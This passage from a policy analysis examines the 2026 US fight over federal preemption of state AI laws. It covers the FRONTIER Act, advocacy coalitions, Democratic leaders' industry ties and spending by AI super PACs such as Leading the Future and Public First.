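In that letter, which Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) reproduces in full, the groups conceded that parts of the draft were worth passing but thought Congress could pass them without preempting state laws. They mainly argued that nobody can cleanly separate how a company develops a model from how it deploys one. If a state bans chatbots from helping users build a biological weapon, for example, a company complies mainly by training its model to refuse, and can then argue in court that the state has regulated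 development. The groups thought companies could challenge laws on child sexual abuse material or discriminatory lending in the same way.

This may overstate what the draft would have done. A judge could decide that a law "specifically" regulates development only if it tells companies how to build a model, and uphold a law that only forbids certain results. To show that companies would push for the broader reading, the groups pointed to AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots and children. Critics had complained that the bill would force companies to change how they trained their models, even though it was written as a rule about deployment. The groups' source was a post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and a critic's complaint is weak evidence of what a court would accept.

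The groups' argument about cost was stronger. They expected companies to challenge nearly any state AI law as a rule about development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case to avoid years of litigation. Colorado's retreat a month earlier made this more plausible. A three-year limit wouldn't help much, since a lawsuit can easily last that long.

### The FRONTIER Act and its change of direction

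Obernolte and Trahan responded on 23 July by introducing only the frontier safety portion of the proposal, as a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties would increase with a developer's size. The strictest would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill also added an emergency power for the secretary of commerce to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

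Preemption became narrower in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their protections for minors. This answered much of the June complaint about child safety and civil rights, though companies could still dispute when a rule for users became an obligation on developers.

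States that had already passed frontier AI laws still stood to lose them. The clause covered existing laws despite the word "new", and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The summary gave no end date for preemption, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their first safety plans, so a state's law could stop applying before its federal replacement started. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases, asked the sponsors to close that gap.

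The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticized this and the remaining preemption. ARI is an AI policy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called the omission odd, because the bill would let anyone report an incident to the government but would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

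The changes won over at least one earlier critic. Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, now supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases. But the bill made little progress. The House had referred it to Energy and Commerce, and secondarily to Science, Space, and Technology. On 1 September Trahan was still urging Energy and Commerce to take it up, according to *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in September. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

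On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Schumer and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, about a framework that senators were drafting. ARI (2026) published the letter. The signers included groups that focus on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute, and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports. Eight of the 20 organizations, including Demand Progress Action, had also signed the June letter. Together they set three minimum terms for a Senate bill:

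- The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models, including ones that companies use only internally.
- States should be able to add stricter rules of their own.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly met the first two terms. Companies would write their own safety plans, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for them, and outside auditors would check compliance every year. The bill did not meet any part of the third term.

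On 19 November, two weeks after the groups announced their letter on committee posts, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that proposed "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective ones in force. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come.

This was close to what the coalition had asked for in June, and it came from the Democrat the coalition had criticized most. The change doesn't settle the dispute, because someone still has to decide which of two laws is more protective. A state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits, for example, and a company could sue over the comparison. The bill may also lose Republican votes, since Obernolte and his Republican cosponsors had wanted a single national standard from the deal. Unfinished bills expire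 at the end of each two-year Congress, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers in January unless it somehow passes before then. It would probably go first to Energy and Commerce again, under a Democratic chair.

### One national standard or a federal floor

Ted Lieu of California, one of the three leaders of the House Democratic AI commission, argued for federal rules in January 2026. He told Axios, in *Inside Democrats' AI division*, that he had asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Advocacy groups were already objecting to his industry ties, but the argument has merit. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a single large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. A smaller developer may struggle to follow a dozen different laws. People in states without an AI law don't get the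 protections one would provide.

Peters made a similar argument in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), where he preferred the FRONTIER Act to "a fifty-state patchwork". Subramanyam was more practical. He called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted something that could become law before the end of the year. According to Capitol Releases, Trahan had defended the June draft by arguing that it would make the best state laws national while leaving states full power over the use of AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care.

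Supporters of a floor reply that federal law can protect people in every state without stopping any state from doing more. They also dispute that a harmful patchwork exists. The June coalition described the few state laws regulating AI as "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". The frontier laws give this some support. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, but a company that reports to both within 72 hours complies with both. This is weaker evidence about the future, since more states could pass laws and a company might be unable to comply with all of them at once.

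Supporters of a federal floor should admit that it would leave companies with more than one set of rules. They expect Congress to update a national standard too slowly for the country to rely on it alone. Congress's record on technology makes that expectation reasonable, but it also suggests that Congress may never pass a floor either. If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their powers, which suits supporters of a floor better than it suits Democrats who want one standard.

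Individual Democrats don't always fit these camps. Although Lieu wanted federal rules, his commission rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". In Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a bill needed broad support first. He also stressed that the commission did not speak for party leaders, and promised Jeffries a Democratic framework by the end of the year. The groups therefore can't predict a future chair's vote on a particular preemption bill just from whether that person favors a national standard.

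Chamber of Progress, a Democratic-leaning industry ally whose corporate backers have included Amazon, Google and Meta, also called for AI safety standards after the election, Dille reported. Both supporters and opponents of stricter state AI laws could endorse that request, because a federal standard could either set a minimum that states may exceed or bar them from going further.

### What voters told pollsters

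Demand Progress released a poll on 5 December 2025 to show Democratic leaders that backing preemption would lose them votes. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November for Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025). Large majorities of Democrats and independents wanted party leaders to oppose a preemption bill, and 61 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed one. More than half of each group said it would lower their opinion of Jeffries and Schumer.

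The wording probably helped. One question was whether the two leaders should "work hard to block Republicans' policy to prevent states from regulating AI", which identified the policy as Republican. Among Democrats, 56 percent said yes. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Only 4 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to support a preemption bill, yet 14 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a Democrat who did. Few people choose a member of Congress on that issue alone.

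The poll's broader questions are easier to check against independent work. The poll found that 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried that the government would not regulate AI enough. In an early 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The questions and samples differ, so the gaps between the surveys' numbers mean little. But both surveys found that majorities in each party wanted more regulation, so Demand Progress's wording is unlikely to have produced that result.

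The Annenberg figure gives no similar support to the poll's findings on preemption. Someone who thinks Washington has done too little could favor either Trahan's July bill, which would have overridden state frontier AI laws, or the coalition's floor, which would leave them in place.

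## Who counts as an ally of Big Tech

Polls can show Democratic leaders that voters want more regulation of AI, but not which lawmakers would deliver it. Critics of the leadership have tried to judge that from lawmakers' ties to the industry, focusing mostly on the five people who lead the House Democratic AI commission.

Jeffries announced the commission on 9 December 2025. According to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), it would meet throughout 2026 and "develop policy expertise in partnership with the innovation community", other interested groups and the committees that handle AI. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina became co-chairs. Lofgren and Pallone became ex officio co-chairs as ranking members of the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, respectively. Any House Democrat could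 take part.

The commission is a party panel, so it can't approve bills or issue subpoenas. Its tasks were to draft the party's AI agenda, educate other House Democrats, and hold briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups, according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The commission still matters to the dispute over committee posts because Jeffries could pick its leaders without a caucus vote, so his picks are some of the best evidence of whom he trusts on AI. The choices of Pallone and Lofgren are weaker evidence than the other three, since both were already the senior Democrats on their committees. But Jeffries had some choice even among senior committee Democrats, since he gave no seat to Raskin, the senior Democrat on Judiciary.

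### The January letter

The Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that tracks corporate influence on government, and 11 other organizations wrote to Jeffries on 8 January 2026, the day he was due to hold his first meeting with the commission. The signers included the Open Markets Institute, the Center for Digital Democracy and several environmental groups, but not Demand Progress.

The groups wrote that Lofgren had opposed major antitrust legislation and sided with Google against an AI safety bill in California. They also cited industry donations to her, her financial interests in technology companies and her family's ties to them. They accused Lieu of also opposing antitrust legislation and of repeating the industry's argument that guardrails hold back innovation.

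The letter's signers made their longest case against Gottheimer, who had worked for Microsoft and, according to Sludge, owned millions of dollars of its stock. They objected to his bill to loosen rules on banks' use of AI and to his remark that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". They raised much less against Foushee, who had reportedly helped write an "Innovation Agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of center-left House Democrats. They made no charge against Pallone.

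The groups asked Jeffries to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records". They did not explicitly ask him to remove anyone, although they clearly thought he had chosen badly.

Lieu and Foushee responded in Axios, which included no reply from Gottheimer or Lofgren. Lieu defended the goal of a federal standard. Foushee said the commission would try to spread AI's benefits to all Americans, and cited her record on antitrust and civil rights. Jeffries kept the same co-chairs.

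### What the commission did next

In March the four Democrats who lead the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) made similar complaints to the commission. They asked it to oppose preemption and to include labor representatives whenever it sought outside advice, and they warned against giving in to industry efforts to pass "light-touch regulation". Unlike the advocacy groups, these four can vote when the Democratic caucus chooses committee chairs.

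In May the co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026) lists meetings with researchers, students, labor experts, startup founders, companies and state officials. It names a national laboratory, a community college and a Stanford economist but no company, so readers can't tell from it how much of the trip was spent with the industry.

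The commission's most important decision came on 4 June, when the co-chairs rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft within hours of its release. This is the best evidence against the charge that Jeffries had handed AI policy to the industry's allies. It is less conclusive about the co-chairs' position on preemption. In Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said that many of the groups they had consulted objected to the draft, but they did not mention state laws. They opposed the draft "as it currently stands", which left room to support a revised one.

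Six weeks later, 30 organizations wrote to the co-chairs in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). They asked for mandatory bias testing with outside audits, privacy protections, job training and a right for individuals to sue. They also asked the commission to reject any preemption language, and they wanted federal law to recognize "disparate impact" claims, which let people challenge a system that harms a protected group without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

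The tone was much friendlier than in January. The signers thanked the commission for its efforts to consult civil society. One of them was Demand Progress Action, the sister organization of the group that announced the November letter, and it was evidently willing to work with the co-chairs, whatever it thought of their donors. But groups have to lobby whoever holds the post, so their courtesy isn't much of an endorsement.

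The party still had no general position on AI by 10 August, as Axios complained in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026). In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). That week Jeffries told ABC that the commission would "present an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act. Goldstein (2026) replied in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that the commission's leaders had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. The framework, which Lieu promised by the end of the year, should show the commission's loyalties better than its leaders' donors do.

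### Six kinds of evidence

People who like these lawmakers' approach call it "pragmatic". The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasted an alliance of progressives and populists, who want to curb large technology companies, with a coalition of "pragmatic" members of both parties. The center belongs to a think tank that takes money from technology companies. "Pragmatic" is no easier to define than "Big Tech ally", and either label can lead people to judge a policy before they have debated it.

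Critics who use the label rely on campaign contributions, stock holdings, relatives' jobs, votes and bills, public statements, and support from super PACs.

Contributions are the easiest to count, because campaigns have to report the employer of anyone who gives more than $200. They show whom people in the industry want to help or gain access to. But the usual industry totals combine donations from a company's PAC with those from its employees, so a lawmaker with thousands of engineers in the district will look like an ally even if the engineers gave because of abortion or taxes.

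Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, is hard to classify. When Jeffries made him ranking member of the House select committee on China, an advocate told Axios that the choice "could be a big win for Nvidia", the chipmaker. Khanna's spokesperson answered that technology leaders in his district had criticized him. Contribution totals leave out gifts to dark money groups and don't identify lawmakers who agree with the companies without receiving their money.

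Stock is a more personal tie, since the owner loses money if the company does. House members disclose their holdings only in broad ranges, so outsiders can't know the exact value. A strict test based on stock would include anyone with an ordinary retirement fund, because most such funds own shares in Microsoft and Google. It would miss a lawmaker who owns no stock but hopes to lobby for an AI company after leaving Congress.

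A relative's job can create a conflict of interest, particularly if the relative lobbies or shares a household with the lawmaker. A grown child's independent career is much weaker evidence of one. Focusing on relatives can draw attention away from former aides, who often know more about how an office works and can sell that knowledge to a company.

Votes and bills should be the best evidence, since they are what the groups want to influence, but Congress has held few recorded votes on AI that divide Democrats. Democrats were united in opposing even the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

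Sponsoring a bill shows more initiative, but judging anyone by a single bill is risky. Rep. Lori Trahan co-wrote the June draft that more than 130 groups opposed. In September she helped lead the effort described in her *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). By November she was offering to leave stricter state laws in place, so a critic who had called her an industry ally in June would have had to reconsider.

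Public statements are plentiful and easy to make, so they are most useful when they commit a lawmaker to a position on a particular bill. In a December 2025 American Prospect article, Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project faulted Lieu for pairing every call for regulation with a promise to protect innovation. But Foushee and Pallone did the same when the commission was launched, as most Democrats do. Burke also mentioned that Lieu was so impressed by AI that he had introduced legislation written by ChatGPT. This was an odd criticism, because that 2023 resolution urged Congress to make sure AI was safe and respected people's rights.

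Demand Progress has built a public website, AI Money Watch, that uses federal filings to show which candidates have benefited from spending by the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Common Dreams. The site may be the best available clue to whom Demand Progress would consider too close to the industry, but it does not show what standard the November coalition had in mind.

Candidates do not choose who spends money on their behalf, and the law forbids them to coordinate with a super PAC on its advertising. In May 2026 the super PAC Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) pointed out that all three had said AI needed regulation. In April, Tech Oversight and its allies had asked five Democrats endorsed by the super PAC to disavow it. This was a sensible way around the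 problem, because candidates can decide for themselves whether to disavow a group that supports them.

AI companies also disagree about regulation, so it matters whose money supports a candidate. The super PAC Jobs and Democracy spent roughly $1.6 million backing Foushee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It also backed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored his state's frontier AI law and was running for Nadler's House seat. Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors were trying to defeat Bores, while the AI company Anthropic, which has called for more regulation, backed groups on his side, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

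A tracker limited to Leading the Future would leave out the $1.6 million spent for Foushee, while one that counted all AI money would make Bores look like an ally of the industry trying to beat him. Anthropic's spending also deserves scrutiny because the company has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI, but its support isn't evidence that a candidate opposes regulation.

### Gottheimer's record

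Gottheimer fits the label better than anyone else on the commission. Sludge reported that he owned "up to tens of millions of dollars worth of stock" in technology companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Financial disclosures give ranges, so the true figure could be much lower. He has said that an outside manager handles his investments. That would answer a charge of insider trading, but he would still know that he owned a lot of Microsoft stock.

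The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake also supported him, and two of its backers, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, later helped start another super PAC, Leading the Future, according to The American Prospect. Leading the Future endorsed him in 2026. None of the critics says he has a relative who works in the industry.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's bills are more mixed. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would have financial regulators set up "AI Innovation Labs", where firms could test AI products under looser rules and without the usual threat of enforcement. He says his other three AI bills concern cooling for data centers, a research institute at a military college, and protecting American AI from foreign threats. A person could support all three without being close to the industry. But as he describes them, none of the four bills would require an AI company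 to make its products safer.

His position on preemption is less clear. He said in December that Democrats could accept it with suitable exceptions, but in June he joined Lieu and Foushee in rejecting a draft that included some exceptions. Perhaps he found them too narrow, or opposition from unions and civil rights groups made the draft too politically difficult to support. Either way, he would not support every preemption bill, but the groups would still have good reason to worry if he ran a committee that handled one.

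Although he best fits the critics' description, he isn't in line to lead any of the six main AI committees, so he isn't one of the members the groups most need to stop. He might get a subcommittee chair, because he is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee's subcommittee on cyber issues and the National Security Agency.

### The two likely chairs

Lofgren and Pallone will probably each lead a major AI committee, so mistakes about them would matter more.

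Lofgren is the second-largest recipient of internet industry money among current House Democrats, according to Sludge. That total covers more than 30 years of representing the San Jose area, where technology companies are the main employers. The Revolving Door Project cited December 2021 news articles for its claims about her investments and her family. Those claims could have been accurate then and out of date by 2026, and without a current disclosure form, neither is a good reason to deny her a post.

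Her policy record is a better reason for concern. In 2021 she opposed her party's antitrust bills against the largest platforms, and in 2024 she opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions. She argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Many academics made the same objection, so her opposition doesn't prove that she was doing Google a favor, but it does suggest that she might resist the kind of frontier safety law that some of the groups want.

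Other parts of her record are evidence against calling her an ally of Big Tech. She co-wrote the Online Privacy Act, which would have given people new rights over their data and created a federal agency to enforce them. She has also begun preparing her committee's investigations of technology companies and federal agencies. The Science Committee has less power over companies than Energy and Commerce does, which limits the damage a lenient chair could do.

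The critics disagree about Pallone. The Revolving Door Project's letter did not criticize him, but four weeks earlier, in The American Prospect, Burke had counted him among Big Tech's allies because of a 2022 privacy bill that would have replaced state data protection laws with what Burke considered a weaker national standard.

That description omits a lot. The bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed Pallone's committee 53 to 2. Many consumer and civil rights groups supported it because most states had no privacy law at all, while California officials fought it because their state already had one. Many of the industry's critics also found Pallone's bargain acceptable.

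The 2022 bill is still the most useful fact about him for anyone worried about preemption. When he announced his part in the AI commission, he rejected "blanket moratoriums" and praised the states' work, but the bill shows that he was once prepared to give up state laws in return for federal rules he thought strong enough. The groups could not have learned that from a list of his donors. They would do better to ask him what federal rules he would accept in return for giving up state AI laws.

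### Jeffries and Schumer

The groups addressed their request to two men whom critics also describe as close to the industry. Legum (2026), in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*, examined federal filings on Jeffries' donors. The PACs of Amazon, Dell and Microsoft each gave his campaign $10,000, the most such PACs may give a candidate for a primary and general election combined. The PACs of Oracle, the media company Skydance and the rocket company Blue Origin gave $5,000 each, and Meta's gave $3,000.

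These gifts total $48,000, which is very little for a party leader, but groups associated with him received larger sums. Brian Schimpf, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, gave $100,000 to one of Jeffries' joint fundraising committees in April. Meta gave $10 million to two dark money groups associated with the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate, and the same amount to their Republican counterparts. A company that gives equally to both parties probably wants access to whoever wins, so the gift is better evidence of Meta's plans than of either leader's opinions.

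Legum also criticized Jeffries' statements. Jeffries calls the industry "the innovation community" and opposes a national moratorium on new data centers. In September he demanded "decisive congressional action immediately" on the dangers of advanced AI and said leading figures in the field were now asking for the same thing. Legum took this as a sign that Jeffries was following the executives' lead.

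That goes too far, because if a lawmaker counts as the industry's friend both for resisting regulation and for demanding it, nothing he says can clear him. It is fair to say that companies may prefer rules about remote catastrophes to rules about electricity bills or monopoly power, but the way to judge Jeffries is by which rules he supports. He had avoided taking a position on preemption in December 2025, which is a better reason to doubt him than $3,000 from Meta.

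The main new charge against Schumer is that his daughter has taken a job at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future. Burke (2026) made the claim in September in *Schumer's Daughter Imperils Potential Landslide*. It comes from an advocacy group that opposes Schumer's approach to the industry, and it should be treated as an allegation until a news organization or the family confirms it.

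Even if the claim about Schumer's daughter's work is accurate, it would prove little about how he would act. Senate ethics rules mainly address legislation that narrowly benefits a senator or close relatives, and a general AI law would not qualify. Schumer could ease most of the concern by saying whether his daughter's work involves lobbying and by keeping her out of his office's business. His record on the 2022 antitrust bills, which he never brought to a vote, is more relevant to the groups' request.

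In November, *The Washington Sun* reported that one of Jeffries' aides had used Anthropic's Claude to build Caucus Pulse, a program that tracked the public statements and social media posts of House Democrats and their factions. The Sun had found the code in a public repository, according to Walker (2026), *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. The aide had bought tens of thousands of lawmakers' posts from X.

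Jeffries' spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, said Jeffries had not known about the program. She called it "a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity" that used no official resources. The code described its user as an analyst in the leader's research and writing operation, and the aide wanted to improve Jeffries' messaging. "Personal capacity" therefore understates the program's connection to the aide's job, but this doesn't contradict her statement that Jeffries was unaware.

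Caucus Pulse is poor evidence of an alliance with Big Tech. Many offices that favor strict AI laws use commercial AI tools, and staff have always tracked what members say in public. It might matter more to Jeffries' relations with his colleagues, who may be unhappy to learn that his office was sorting them by faction in the weeks before they vote on committee chairs.

### Whether regulators need industry ties

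Lawmakers with industry ties can fairly answer that someone has to understand the technology. After the Bay Area trip, Gottheimer said that to get AI policy right, members needed to "hear directly from the people building, studying, and teaching it". Companies do know things about their models that nobody else does, and a committee that never spoke to them could easily require a safety test that doesn't work or ban something harmless.

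Members can learn from companies without owning their stock or taking their money. Lieu has a degree in computer science, which probably helps him more at a markup than attending fundraisers would. Committees can hire engineers and call academics, though some of those academics also rely on industry funding. The Congressional Labor Caucus asked the commission to hear from workers, who see what AI systems do in a warehouse or a hospital after the sale. A chair with subpoena power can demand a company's internal test results, which executives may never share in a friendly conversation.

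Critics should be slower to count experience in the industry against someone than money from it. The charges against Gottheimer include his years at Microsoft. But Bores worked at the data company Palantir before he sponsored New York's frontier AI law, and a rule against former technology employees would have kept him out too.

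## Industry money in 2026 and what research says it buys

Technology donors spent heavily on the 2026 elections but disagreed about AI regulation. In their most expensive AI fight, investors and an OpenAI executive opposed people from a rival AI company. Critics of the Democratic leadership often cite this money as a reason to distrust the leaders' choices on AI. Whether the money should count against a prospective committee chair depends on what donors get for it. Political scientists have studied that question for decades, mostly in other industries.

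### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, registered in August 2025 and advocates overriding state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on journalist Molly White's spending tracker, lists four super PACs in the network. One, also called Leading the Future, raises most of the money and passes it on. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October, supports candidates who favor data centers. The network also has a dark money group, Build American AI.

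Its organizers modeled it on the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, and the two groups share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, then using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation and reward friends in both parties.

Four people gave almost all the money that Leading the Future disclosed. The group had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Everyone else together gave less than 1 percent.

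Leading the Future reported to the FEC that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and had $39.3 million left. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave the $25 million it raised in the next three months, and its disclosed total barely changed after that. In the autumn, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

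In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported, but its super PACs had disclosed only $80.8 million by December. The other $60 million or so may include pledges that donors never paid, or gifts to Build American AI, which doesn't have to report them.

By December the network had spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores. Eight candidates accounted for more than half the total, and the other 42 races averaged about $400,000 each.

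### The Democrats it backed

On 15 April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other organizations asked five House Democrats to disavow the super PAC's endorsement: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The signers included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several foundations that parents set up after losing a child. They argued that the network was trying "to do at the ballot box what they cannot do" in Congress, which is to preempt state AI laws.

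They also called its donors President Trump's biggest backers. The claim has some basis, since technology executives who attended a White House meeting on AI in September had given more than $200 million to Trump's super PAC and favorite projects, according to Public Citizen's *Tech Executives At AI Roundtable Donated Over $200 Million* (2026). But a donor can support Trump and still want the same AI law as some Democrats, so the charge was mainly about party loyalty.

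The signers did not discuss what any of the five had done about AI, and the five have little in common. Clarke has repeatedly introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check their automated systems for bias and other harms. Subramanyam had not yet joined the Obernolte-Trahan preemption draft, which came out in June. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) announced the appeal the day the groups sent it, so it includes no replies. None of the five seems to have publicly rejected the endorsement since, and none was among the eight candidates on whom the network spent the most.

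QuitGPT, which organizes a boycott of ChatGPT, has asked politicians more generally to pledge to refuse the network's support. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 organizations behind the pledge, including Indivisible, End Citizens United and the climate group Sunrise. About as many signed the November letter on committee posts, but the two coalitions may share few members.

The Democrats the network supported did well where they were already likely to win. Gottheimer and Ritchie Torres of New York both kept seats that forecasters had rated solidly Democratic, according to election-night results (White, *Election results*). In the Illinois primaries in March, the network spent $1.1 million supporting former representative Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent nearly $20 million on that state's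 Democratic primaries and lost more often than they won (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

Among the eight candidates who drew the most money, only Joseph Morelle of New York was in line to lead a committee. The network spent nearly $1 million to support Morelle, the ranking member on House Administration. That committee doesn't handle AI bills, but it has authority over election law, including the rules for super PACs. The network may simply have liked Morelle's views on AI, but groups worried about industry money have some reason to ask him about campaign finance reform.

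### AI money for regulation

Public First, the main rival network, supports stricter AI safeguards and gets much of its money from people at Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One of the network's three super PACs raised $3.4 million that spring, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

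Sledge reported that Anthropic had given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group that receives money for research or lobbying can spend more of its other income on campaigns. Public First is as much an industry-funded network as its rival.

The two networks clashed most directly in Manhattan's Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

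Leading the Future's donors paid $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner also supports regulation. The group's co-founder Josh Vlasto responded that it would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In the same article, an advocate of regulation argued that the attacks had drawn attention to Bores and brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be true, but his supporters also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, so we can't tell from the result what effect the attacks had on their own.

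Public First's $1.6 million of advertising for Valerie Foushee in North Carolina may have made more difference. She led by only a little over 1,000 votes after the March primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and went on to win. In a race that close, the advertising could have saved her seat, but so could many other things. Foushee is a member of Jeffries' commission, and the donors who funded the advertising want more regulation.

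Other AI groups don't fit easily on either side. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent about $2 million on Republicans in Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, all of whom lost (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). One of its ads promoted AI while warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost. Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation. It spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, in a Colorado primary, and he went on to unseat a Republican.

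### How much the money mattered at the polls

Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who took the count from White's tracker. Leading the Future spent less than half of that. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million by the end of the primaries, before both pulled back. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, where the money was most likely to affect which party controlled Congress.

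The exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent between about $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the source, to help the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By then, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

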